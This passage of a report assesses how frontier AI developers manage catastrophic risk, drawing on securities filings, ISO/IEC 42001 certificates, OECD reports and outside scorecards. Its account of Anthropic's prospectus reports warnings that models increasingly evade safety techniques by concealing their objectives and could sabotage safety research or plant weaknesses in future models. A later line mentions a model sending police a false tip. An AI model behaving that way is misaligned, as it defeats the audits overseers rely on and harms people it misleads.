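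## What do securities filings, certificates and reports to the OECD add?

Companies also describe how they manage risk when they write for investors, auditors and governments. Microsoft's annual report outlines an enterprise risk management (ERM) programme but does not connect it to catastrophic risks from AI models. Anthropic warns investors at length about such risks, and one sentence in its filings suggests that it tracks an internal indicator that is close to its limit. Certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, are good evidence that several developers keep records of AI risks, but not of what those records contain.

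### Anthropic's prospectus

A company selling shares to the American public for the first time usually files a Form S-1, which describes its business, finances and risks. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November.

The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing is unusually long. It takes up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). It has about 69,800 words, more than four times as many as the risk section of Meta's IPO filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

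*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning from the filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also warns that Claude does a growing share of the company's coding and research, including safety research, and that a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into future models.

These passages are "risk factors", which are legal warnings about what could reduce the value of an investment. Shareholders who lose money may sue a company that failed to mention a serious danger, so its lawyers have good reason to list as many as they can. A risk register is for managers, who need to know how likely each danger is, who is dealing with it and when to review it.

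Rewritten as a risk factor, the invented entry SEC-07 might read, "An intruder could steal our model weights, which could harm our business." That statement would be true whether the chance of theft was 1% or 50%, and nobody would have to revise it when the number of contractor accounts rose from 10 to 27.

Risk factors also describe harm in terms of how it could affect investors. Anthropic warns that its models could improve too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place, and that the resulting incidents, regulation or reputational damage could hurt its business. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus to cover them.

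Commentators disagree about how frank Anthropic was. Nolan calls the warnings perhaps the wildest that any company has made before going public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic played down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most alignment problems as ordinary ones. Both have a point, because the warnings are startling for a prospectus but much less useful than Anthropic's Risk Reports, which discuss particular safeguards and rate the remaining risk.

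Two of the warnings do concern how Anthropic manages risk. The first is that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". Anthropic's February Risk Report listed audits for dangerous goals among the company's main safeguards against sabotage. If those audits are becoming less reliable, whoever owned the sabotage entry in a risk register would have to reassess the remaining risk, even if no model had misbehaved.

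Anthropic's second warning is that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. If Anthropic can't insure against such an incident, it will have to pay for the harm itself until its money runs out, and the victims will bear the rest.

Nolan also notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. This is his personal estimate for AI in general, not a rating of the risk from Anthropic's models or a limit on the risk the company will accept.

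### A warning about a threshold

Anthropic added a more specific warning a week later, in an amendment of 2 November. It told investors that it "may imminently meet" its Responsible Scaling Policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It based this on internal estimates and its expectations for future models.

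This is close to an amber reading on a key risk indicator. One of Anthropic's tests is whether AI has doubled the pace of its research, and in August the company did not yet believe that this had happened. Anthropic could hardly tell investors that its internal estimates put it near a limit unless it was making those estimates, so the sentence is some of the best public evidence that a developer internally uses an indicator with a limit.

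This still falls well short of publishing the indicator. "Imminently" could describe progress at either 1.6 or 1.9 times the normal pace, and investors don't know how often Anthropic updates its estimate. Crossing the threshold also wouldn't necessarily lead to a delay, because Anthropic has committed to delaying such models only in certain competitive situations.

Anthropic also has a commercial reason to want this number to rise. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as describing a business plan built on "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not manage this. Beasley and colleagues distinguish risk indicators from performance indicators, but the speed of AI-led research would be a risk indicator under the safety policy and a performance indicator under the business plan. A manager rewarded for faster research might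 be reluctant to report that it had become too fast.

### Who can stop a release, and what a delay would cost

The prospectus also describes how Anthropic decides whether to release a model, and *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) summarises the process. Before each release, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team analyses abilities that could help cyberattackers. Anthropic then decides case by case whether to delay the model, restrict access to it or keep it from general use. A safety and risk committee of the board helps to oversee the models' safety and security.

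The committee is a useful detail because it gives some directors a specific duty to look at these risks. But it only helps to oversee decisions, which is a weaker role than making them. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar quoted in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), did not think he had seen any explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision.

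Listing on the stock market may not add much independent oversight. Anthropic counts as a "controlled company", which allows it to skip some of Nasdaq's rules on independent directors, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board.

Stokel-Walker reports that an October 2025 memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and California's attorney general gives the company's Safety and Security Committee explicit authority to halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds. The memorandum is clearer than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and goes further, since the committee can act without the full board and can apply a stricter standard than management's.

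The power to delay a model is of little use if the company can't afford the delay. Sharma proposes that boards ask their finance chiefs what a 90-day delay would cost before approving a launch. Anthropic's filings allow a rough estimate. Rijo reports that the company has committed to spending about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on computing. If it paid in equal instalments, 90 days of payments would come to about $11 billion ($895 billion ÷ 20 × 90/365). That is about 8% of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz estimates the company has on hand, and existing models would continue to earn money during the delay.

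The real payments will not be equal, and Anthropic could also lose customers if it delayed. Even so, the figures suggest that it could survive a three-month delay. The pressure to release would come mostly from the fear of falling behind, which is harder for a finance chief to estimate.

Sharma also wants companies to record the reasons for any decision to override a pause, and the name of the person responsible, before the release. A company with a working register would already do this, because it would need a written exception to leave a risk above its ceiling.

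### Microsoft's annual report

Companies whose shares already trade in the United States must state in their annual report, Form 10-K, whether they have integrated cybersecurity risk management into their overall risk management. Anthropic will have to do the same in its first annual report.

Microsoft gave a detailed answer for the year to June 2026. It has an Enterprise Risk Management organisation, whose structure follows COSO's guidelines and aligns with ISO 31000. Twice a year, the organisation runs a risk assessment that "documents the priority and status" of the most significant risks to the company's strategies and ambitions, and links those risks to efforts to reduce them.

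Microsoft describes something very similar to a risk register in this passage, though it doesn't use the term. The record is renewed every six months and gives a priority, a status and a response for each major risk, which are among a register's main fields. On the ladder of evidence, this is a description of a process. It is also a statement to investors, and a company can face legal action for misleading them.

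Some of Microsoft's other arrangements resemble the setting of risk appetite. An executive-level Cybersecurity Governance Council approves the results of the security risk assessment and determines "the appropriate cybersecurity risk level", which Microsoft does not publish. The board reviews cybersecurity at least every quarter, and hears about the top risks and progress towards goals for reducing them.

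It is uncertain whether any of this covers severe risks from AI models. The passage on ERM lists cybersecurity among the risks that ERM includes, but does not mention AI. The theft of a model's weights is a cybersecurity risk, so the programme would presumably cover something like SEC-07. Microsoft also warns that "employee access may not be updated or removed on a timely basis", which is very close to the cause in that entry. Microsoft has experienced this problem, as state-backed hackers broke into an old test account in late 2023 and later reached some of the company's source code.

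Microsoft has a separate risk factor on AI, which covers flawed training data, offensive or inaccurate content, users who become dependent on AI companions, and systems that behave in ways its policies do not allow. It acknowledges possible harm to society but does not mention weapons of mass destruction or loss of control, which are among the main concerns of safety frameworks. It also does not mention the enterprise risk management (ERM) programme.

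Microsoft's safety framework places the company's frontier AI work under existing corporate governance, so the Enterprise Risk Management group may receive the results of dangerous-capability tests. If it does, Microsoft could confirm this in one sentence without revealing anything sensitive.

Even if AI is on the group's list, the way a company ranks risks can make a public catastrophe look small. If Microsoft paid for all the damage from an incident at SB 53's threshold of $1 billion in property damage, it would spend about 15% of the quarterly dividend of almost $6.8 billion that it declared in June 2026. Lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers could make the cost much higher. But a programme that ranks risks only by their effect on the company could put a delay in building data centres above an incident that ruined thousands of other people. To avoid this, the company would need to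 score harm to outsiders separately.

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia must answer the same question about cybersecurity every year. They must also describe the board's role in overseeing risk in the proxy statements they send shareholders before annual meetings. Neither rule specifically requires them to discuss catastrophic risks from AI. A company could comply by explaining how it deals with hackers, lawsuits and currency movements. Investors would learn that it has a risk department, but not whether that department sees the results of tests of its AI models' knowledge of biological weapons.

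### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

Public filings rely on the company's own account, whereas a certificate requires an outsider to look at the company's records. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, processes and records an organisation uses to manage its AI. CEPA, a think tank, lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as certificate holders.

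The standard requires much of what goes into a risk register. An organisation must set criteria that separate acceptable AI risks from unacceptable ones. It must then assess its risks at planned intervals, considering how likely they are and how they could affect the organisation, individuals and society. It must also record the results, and designated managers must approve any risk that remains after treatment.

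A certified developer should therefore have a documented assessment of at least some AI risks, along with criteria for accepting them. Certification is stronger evidence than a passing mention of risk tracking in a safety framework, because an independent auditor has examined the system. But the standard lets each organisation set its own criteria, so two companies that accept very different levels of risk could both pass.

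According to Nexurion, an unofficial guide to the standard, the organisation also defines the certificate's scope and declares which of the standard's 38 controls apply. The auditor certifies the management system, not a model or a product, after examining a sample of evidence that the system is operating.

The certificates' stated scopes differ a good deal. Microsoft's certification page lists only Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. These are office assistants, so the certificate is weak evidence of how Microsoft manages the risks of training a new frontier model. OpenAI claims much broader coverage, for its consumer and business AI products and models, according to Bright Defense's *ISO 42001 Moves From AI Standard To Vendor Requirement*, a blog post from a compliance company. The certificates that CEPA attributes to Google and Amazon are for their cloud businesses and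 may not cover the teams that develop their most capable models.

Anthropic had announced its certificate by January 2025. It says the certificate is for "our AI management system" and has made the document available through its online Trust Center.

The eleven-month gap in the company's biological weapons filters began about four months later. This does not mean the auditor was careless, because the feedback platforms may have been outside the scope, and even an audit during those months could easily have missed the gap. If filters had failed on one of a company's 50 services, an auditor who checked ten at random would have only a 20% chance of choosing that one.

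CEPA makes a similar distinction. A certificate confirms that a company has a process for identifying and managing AI risks, but it doesn't guarantee that nobody can misuse Claude. A corporate customer may mainly want to know that the process exists. For catastrophic risks, the more important questions are whether the company's list of risks includes biological weapons, how the company rated them and what level of risk its managers approved. A developer could answer the first question by publishing the headings of its assessment and keeping the rest private.

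### Reports under the Hiroshima Process

Some developers have also reported on their risk management to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The G7 governments drew up a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through the Hiroshima AI Process. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes the voluntary system for reporting on this code. The system began in February 2025 and received 25 reports in its first round.

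The reports follow seven themes set out in the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*. Three of them are risk identification and evaluation; risk management and information security; and organisational governance and incident handling. These themes are relevant to registers, tolerances and indicators, but none of these three terms appears in the seven headings. A company could therefore write at length about testing its models without explaining who keeps the list of risks or how much risk the board accepts.

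Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all took part. The OECD (2025) analysed the responses and found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, such as adversarial testing and AI tools that help them understand how a model behaves. Larger technology companies tended to have more advanced practices, particularly for assessing risks to society. That is plausible, but the companies were describing themselves. Large companies can also afford more people to write a thorough report, so some of the difference may be in how well they described their practices.

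Companies' answers in their reports to the OECD are hard to compare. *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) notes that they vary widely, partly because the reporting tool is unstructured. If one company mentions a risk tolerance and another does not, the second may have understood the question differently. An omission from these reports is therefore weaker evidence that a company lacks a practice than an omission from a document that has to cover a specific list of topics.

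Hersey also found that companies emphasised the influence of European legislation on how they govern AI. The EU Code of Practice may therefore be encouraging developers to adopt parts of the three tools even where no other government asks for them.

The OECD has since designed a second version of the framework to bring in more kinds of organisation. More reports would give a wider picture but would not make the answers easier to compare. Narrower questions would help more, such as who approved the company's limit on catastrophic risk and when they last reviewed it.

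## How do outside assessors score the companies, and how far can the scores be trusted?

Outside assessors mostly agree that Anthropic and OpenAI have the strongest published safety frameworks, but that even these have serious gaps. SaferAI scored Anthropic's framework at 34% and OpenAI's at 33%. In the Future of Life Institute's latest index, no company earned better than a C+ overall. The institute borrows SaferAI's criteria, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent assessments would be. None of these assessors inspects internal records, so readers cannot tell from the scores whether a company uses risk registers, risk appetite statements or key risk indicators internally.

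### SaferAI's study of twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues based their 65 criteria on the risk management framework by Campos and colleagues, which adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion has a checklist of things that a published safety framework should contain. The criteria fall into four groups, or dimensions, each worth a quarter of the overall score:

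- **Risk identification:** listing known risks, searching for unknown ones and working out how each could lead to harm
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** setting a risk tolerance, and choosing indicators and limits that put it into practice
- **Risk treatment:** safeguards, evidence that they work and monitoring after release
- **Risk governance:** decision-making, oversight, audit, culture and transparency

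A framework can receive one of seven scores on each criterion.

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention of the practice |
| 10% | A bare acknowledgement, with almost no detail |
| 25% | Partial coverage, with few details |
| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive coverage |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

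A firm promise such as "we will" scores higher than an optional one such as "we may consider". On some criteria, a company can earn full marks in either of two ways. For example, it can describe rigorous tests of its own or commit to rigorous tests by outsiders.

One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency between companies. There were 780 scores, covering twelve companies on 65 criteria. For each one, the study gives quotations from the company's framework, an explanation and suggestions for improvement, so readers can see how the researchers reached it. This material runs to more than 100,000 words in total.

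The study excludes system cards, research papers and internal practice. SaferAI's first assessment, in 2024, counted every public document, but this favoured companies that published a lot. Stelling and colleagues also regard a framework as a lasting commitment, whereas a system card may describe something a company did only once. But the scores therefore miss some of the best evidence. For example, OpenAI would get no credit for the test results in Astra's system card.

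The overall results are as follows.

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
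| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 51% |

The four dimensions count equally, so Anthropic's overall score is the average of its four scores, (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4 = 34.25, which rounds to 34%.

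Within each dimension, some criteria count for more than others. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (July 2025), a grading sheet, lists weights for nearly the same criteria as Stelling and colleagues used. Setting a risk tolerance makes up 35% of its dimension, or about 9% of the overall score (0.35 × 0.25). If they used the same weights, OpenAI could raise its overall score from 33% to about 41% by publishing a risk tolerance that earned full marks.

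Naming an owner for every key risk counts for much less. In the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), governance is a quarter of the overall score, decision-making is a quarter of governance, and naming risk owners is a quarter of decision-making. Naming owners can therefore add at most 1.6 points to the overall score (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0156), so a company could adopt this important part of a risk register with little effect on its score.

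### The peer ceiling

The "peer ceiling" is the score of an imaginary framework that combines the best practice from all twelve companies. To calculate it, Stelling and colleagues took the highest score any company achieved on each criterion and applied the usual weights. The resulting scores on the four dimensions are 47%, 28%, 54% and 75%, which average 51%.

The assessors argue that developers could score much higher by adopting commitments that at least one company has already made. This is a good answer to a company that calls a commitment impractical. But the higher score combines commitments from different companies, and nobody has shown that one company could keep all of them at once.

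The 28% ceiling for risk analysis and evaluation also appears too low. It equals OpenAI's score, which would be correct only if no other company beat OpenAI on any criterion in that dimension. But Meta scored 22% on setting a risk tolerance, and OpenAI scored 16%. With the July 2025 weights, replacing OpenAI's score with Meta's adds about two points (0.35 × 6), so the ceiling should be at least 30%. The overall ceiling would rise by only about half a point, which does not affect the study's main argument.

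### How precise the scores are

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is too small to mean much. The July 2025 sheets provide a rough check, because the two companies' frameworks probably did not change between the two sets of scores. Anthropic released version 2.2 of its framework in May 2025 and did not replace it until February 2026, and OpenAI published version 2 of its framework in April 2025. The table adds figures from the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) to those from the other two sheets.

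| Dimension | Anthropic, July 2025 | Anthropic, later study | OpenAI, July 2025 | OpenAI, later study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 28% | 26% | 27% | 32% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 26% | 21% | 34% | 28% |
| Governance | 48% | 49% | 38% | 35% |

Scores for what was probably the same text changed by as much as six points. Some of this may come from changes to the criteria and some may come from judgement, since Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between 25% and 50% is not always sharp. The score changes partly cancel out in an overall average, but a one-point gap between two companies is still well within the uncertainty.

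The ranking also depends on weighting the four dimensions equally. If risk identification counted twice as much as each of the others, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by 33.0% to 32.6%. Larger differences are more reliable. No weighting could put Cohere above G42, for example, because Cohere scores lower in all four dimensions.

Some figures in the study are inconsistent. G42's governance score is 38% in the overall table but 42% elsewhere. Its overall score of 24% matches the lower figure, since (17 + 18 + 24 + 38) ÷ 4 = 24.25, while the higher one would give 25%. G42 would come third either way. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which is a bigger reason to be cautious about that ranking, although Stelling and colleagues disclose it.

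The scores are also out of date for several companies. A new assessment could credit Anthropic for its Risk Reports and mark it down for its weaker commitment to pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that SaferAI updated its public ratings in July 2026, so 34% may no longer be SaferAI's latest score for Anthropic.

### Promises and quality

Stelling and colleagues check whether a framework describes a practice, not how good the practice is. A company could score well for defining precise capability thresholds even if it set them so high that a model would cause serious harm before reaching one. It could also score well for promising an outside audit, then hire an auditor who knows little about AI.

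A low score does not prove that a company manages risk badly either. The study deliberately uses a demanding standard, based on industries that have had decades to develop their methods. Stelling and colleagues still argue that a low-scoring framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. That is a reasonable judgement of the document, but the company may manage risk better than its document suggests.

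The choice of standard can greatly change a company's score. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Safety Policies* gave Anthropic 82% and Amazon 58% for how well their policies matched a list of best practices. SaferAI later gave them 34% and 18%. Both put Anthropic well ahead of Amazon, but they give very different impressions of how much Anthropic has left to do. The two assessments covered different documents and different practices, so the lower scores do not show that either company got worse.

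### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes its AI Safety Index about twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition, its fourth, assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, which range from safety frameworks to harms that have already happened. The institute gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey, which five completed.

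A panel of seven experts then gave letter grades. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Each expert graded only the domains that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the domain scores for an overall score. An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0 and a C 2.0, and a plus or minus adds or subtracts 0.3.

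The table compares the results with the Future of Life Institute's previous edition, from December 2025.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, December 2025 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C+ | C |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- |
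| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | F | D- |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D+ | D |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | Not graded | F |

Letter grades can exaggerate small changes. OpenAI fell from C+ to C when its score dropped 0.03 points to 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The institute's text gives the grade as C+ in one place, but its table gives C, which fits the scale.

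The safety frameworks domain is the most relevant to risk registers, risk appetite and key risk indicators. Reviewers judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed, pointing to its definitions, thresholds and threat analysis. They credited Google DeepMind with tying its security to RAND's levels. They complained that companies rarely put numbers on their thresholds and that independent oversight was weak throughout. SaferAI had found the same problems.

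Anthropic's grade in this domain rose from C+ to B- even though it had withdrawn its promise to pause unilaterally. A single letter grade cannot show both that a framework became more detailed and that one of its most important commitments weakened.

The domain also covers more than frameworks. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have not published a framework, and on that basis alone all four might have failed, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, partly because they have dedicated safety teams. xAI's grade fell from D+ to D even though both editions list the same framework from August 2025. The panel gained a new member between editions, and reviewers may have judged the same text more strictly once other companies had improved theirs.

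The institute does not publish individual reviewers' grades, so a C could mean that every reviewer chose C, or that half chose B and half chose D. SaferAI's method is easier to check because readers can see the reason for every score.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute that assigns the grades has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that its panel includes prominent researchers and advocates who share serious concerns about advanced AI. Some of the indicators reflect the institute's priorities. Under information sharing, the institute records whether companies completed its own survey and whether they endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could reject that proposal and still have excellent risk management. These indicators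 affect the overall grade but not the grade for safety frameworks.

### UC Berkeley's assessment

*No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (eWeek, 2026) reports that UC Berkeley researchers assessed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in April 2026 against high-priority risk management practices for general-purpose AI. The researchers found that the companies followed these practices to varying degrees, and called for better documentation and controls in areas such as risk assessment and the management of models after release. These findings broadly agree with SaferAI's, but eWeek's summary gives no scores and does not mention risk registers, risk appetite or key risk indicators.

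The practices probably come from Berkeley's own guidance, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), which sets out what developers of these models should do. Tech Policy Press' *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* describes an earlier trial in which the Berkeley team applied the guidance to four older models (GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2). The team used public information to rate how fully the developer had followed each step as high, medium or low, or as "unclear" if they could not find enough information.

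That fourth rating, "unclear", is useful for judging tools that companies normally keep private. An assessor could give it to a company that has an excellent risk register but never mentions one in its framework. SaferAI's scale has no such option, so a practice missing from the framework scores 0%. Stelling and colleagues chose their criteria because they think companies should document these practices publicly, so the zero is a fair criticism of the company's disclosure, but a reader could easily mistake it for a finding about what the company does.

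### Whether the assessments are independent

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute are only partly independent assessors, so any agreement between their scores is weaker evidence that the scores are right than it would be if their methods and evidence were separate. The four indicators in the institute's safety frameworks domain match SaferAI's four dimensions. SaferAI also gave the institute the evidence behind its own assessment, which the institute used to prepare material for its panel.

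The institute's sheets describe each company's framework under SaferAI's headings, but the institute did not use SaferAI's scores. Its panel decides on the grades. The sheets also cover newer documents, including version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework and a new framework that Meta published in April 2026. The index therefore gives a second opinion on how well companies meet SaferAI's criteria, but it doesn't test whether those are the right criteria. If SaferAI overlooked an important practice, the institute would probably overlook it too.

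The overlap used to be greater. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 sheets listed percentage scores under SaferAI's criteria, but its December 2025 sheet on the same subject, *Risk Identification* (2025), replaced the scores with descriptions.

The assessors also know each other's work well. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists among its co-authors Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, who co-wrote the study of twelve frameworks, Trager from the institute's panel and Jessica Newman, who co-wrote Berkeley's guidance. This is normal in a small field and does not suggest that anyone adjusted a score. But people who work together often have similar ideas about good risk management, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among assessors who have not worked together.

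### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

SaferAI scores Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, but the institute ranks Google DeepMind higher both overall and for safety frameworks. AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman that he last updated in September 2025, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

Stelling and colleagues say they score explicit commitments. Meta's framework makes more detailed commitments than Google DeepMind's to work out how harm could happen and to monitor models after release. Google DeepMind uses more optional wording, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other assessors also consider safety research and reports on individual models, where Google DeepMind does better.

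This explains the gap in AI Lab Watch and in the institute's overall grades, but not the difference in the safety frameworks domain, where the institute uses SaferAI's criteria. Newer documents cannot fully explain that difference either. In December 2025, the institute's panel gave Google DeepMind a C+ and Meta a D+ for frameworks. Its evidence included version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, which SaferAI also assessed, and probably the same version of Meta's framework that SaferAI used. The two groups therefore assessed much the same text under the same headings but ranked the two companies in opposite orders.

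Much of the remaining difference must come from what each group considered important. SaferAI puts Meta ahead in three of the four dimensions, but Google DeepMind leads by seven points in risk treatment. If treatment counted twice as much as each other dimension, Google DeepMind would lead overall by 21.6% to 21.0%. The institute lets each reviewer choose the weights. In July 2026, its reviewers praised Meta's analysis of threats but criticised its undisclosed thresholds, its narrow definition of the risks it covers and its board's lack of power over releases. A reviewer who cared most about those weaknesses could easily place Meta lower.

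The two rankings are therefore compatible, because Meta had made more specific promises in some areas and Google DeepMind had more evidence of what it had done in others. The individual criteria are more useful than either ranking for finding out whether either company uses key risk indicators.

### What public scores cannot detect

Public scores can miss a safeguard that has stopped working. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic the highest score for risk treatment during the eleven months when its biological weapons filters were off on its human feedback platforms. They could not have known this, because the framework described Anthropic's safeguards and the company had not yet disclosed the problem. A more detailed scoring system would not have helped unless the assessors could check whether the filters were running.

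The Future of Life Institute has the same difficulty. It has to assume that companies' official reports are true, and it cannot assess how much they invest in protecting model weights because they rarely disclose this. Security reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI, reported by the Financial Times in December 2026, suggest that this gap could be important. The reviews rated the companies on a five-level scale. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts both at or just below level three, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) describes both as below the level three standard set by RAND.

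SaferAI gives Anthropic and OpenAI its two highest scores for risk treatment, which includes protecting their models from theft. Both companies could deserve those scores for what they promise and still be vulnerable to a government's hackers. For example, SEC-07, the invented register entry, says staged thefts must fail 95% of the time, but a company would have to run them to find out how many succeed.

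Public scoring also cannot show whether a board has privately approved a risk limit, or whether managers follow published limits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that transparency alone cannot establish trust in a developer because many relevant details are confidential.

An auditor with access to internal records could answer some of these questions without publishing the details, but outsiders would still need to know enough about the auditor's methods to judge the conclusion. The Future of Life Institute's panel sees an opportunity in Illinois's SB 315, which requires independent audits, but warns that such laws will matter only if officials enforce them rigorously.

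## Which departures from standard risk management are real failings?

Frontier developers have good reasons for some of their departures from standard risk management. Capability thresholds, for example, work better than a grid of scores for catastrophes that have never happened. But it is a real failing when a company doesn't name the owner of a risk, describe in words how much risk it accepts, or give its reasons for weakening a commitment. The newness of AI doesn't explain these failings, and most of them would be easy to fix.

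### How safety frameworks differ from the standards

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford, compares developers' frameworks with risk management standards stage by stage. It covers the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta as they stood in 2025. The standards are ISO 31000 and three related documents: ISO/IEC 23894, which applies ISO 31000 to AI; ISO/IEC Guide 51 on safety; and ISO 14971 on medical devices. Some of the memo's authors work at SaferAI, so its findings aren't fully independent of SaferAI's scores.

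| Stage | What the standards ask for and frameworks often lack | What frameworks add |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Enough resources for the people responsible; continual improvement | Channels for reporting incidents; testing by outsiders |
| Setting limits | Reasons for each limit; a link to severity and likelihood | Thresholds designed for frontier AI |
| Identifying risks | A process for finding risks; an account of what nobody knows yet | A ready list of severe risks |
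| Analysing risks | A way to turn findings into likelihood or severity | Quick checks that trigger deeper tests |
| Judging risks | A record of how the company reached its judgement | Set responses, such as stopping development |
| Treating risks | A plan for putting safeguards in place | Misuse filters and staged releases |

The missing link between test results and risk is probably the most serious item in the table. Suppose a model scores 70% on a test of laboratory knowledge. Under the standards, the developer would then estimate how likely someone is to make a weapon with the model's help, or how much harm that could do. Ziosi and colleagues found that frameworks tend to leave this step unclear and rarely explain how the company combines the results of several tests.

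Frameworks are ahead of the standards in other respects. Microsoft first looks for early signs of a dangerous ability and runs in-depth tests only if it finds them, so it can spend more effort where the danger is greater. Guide 51 covers risk analysis in detail but has no equivalent. Ziosi and colleagues also found that ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 do not explicitly address incident reporting, so a developer could follow all three and still have no procedure for telling the police that its model had sent them a false tip.

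Frameworks and standards conflict in a few places. ISO 31000 defines risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives, so if one objective is to release the best model first, a delay for safety testing also counts as a risk. Guide 51 and ISO 14971 define risk by the probability and severity of harm, which is closer to the purpose of a safety framework. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a February 2026 paper also from Oxford, relies mainly on Guide 51 for this reason. A developer is right to depart from ordinary enterprise risk management here to concentrate on harm to other people.

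Standards also begin with a product's intended use, and a general-purpose model has no single use. That is a fair reason for a framework to give little detail about context when customers will use the model in thousands of ways, but not when the company uses the model itself, because the company then knows which staff have access, what tools the model can reach and what work it does.

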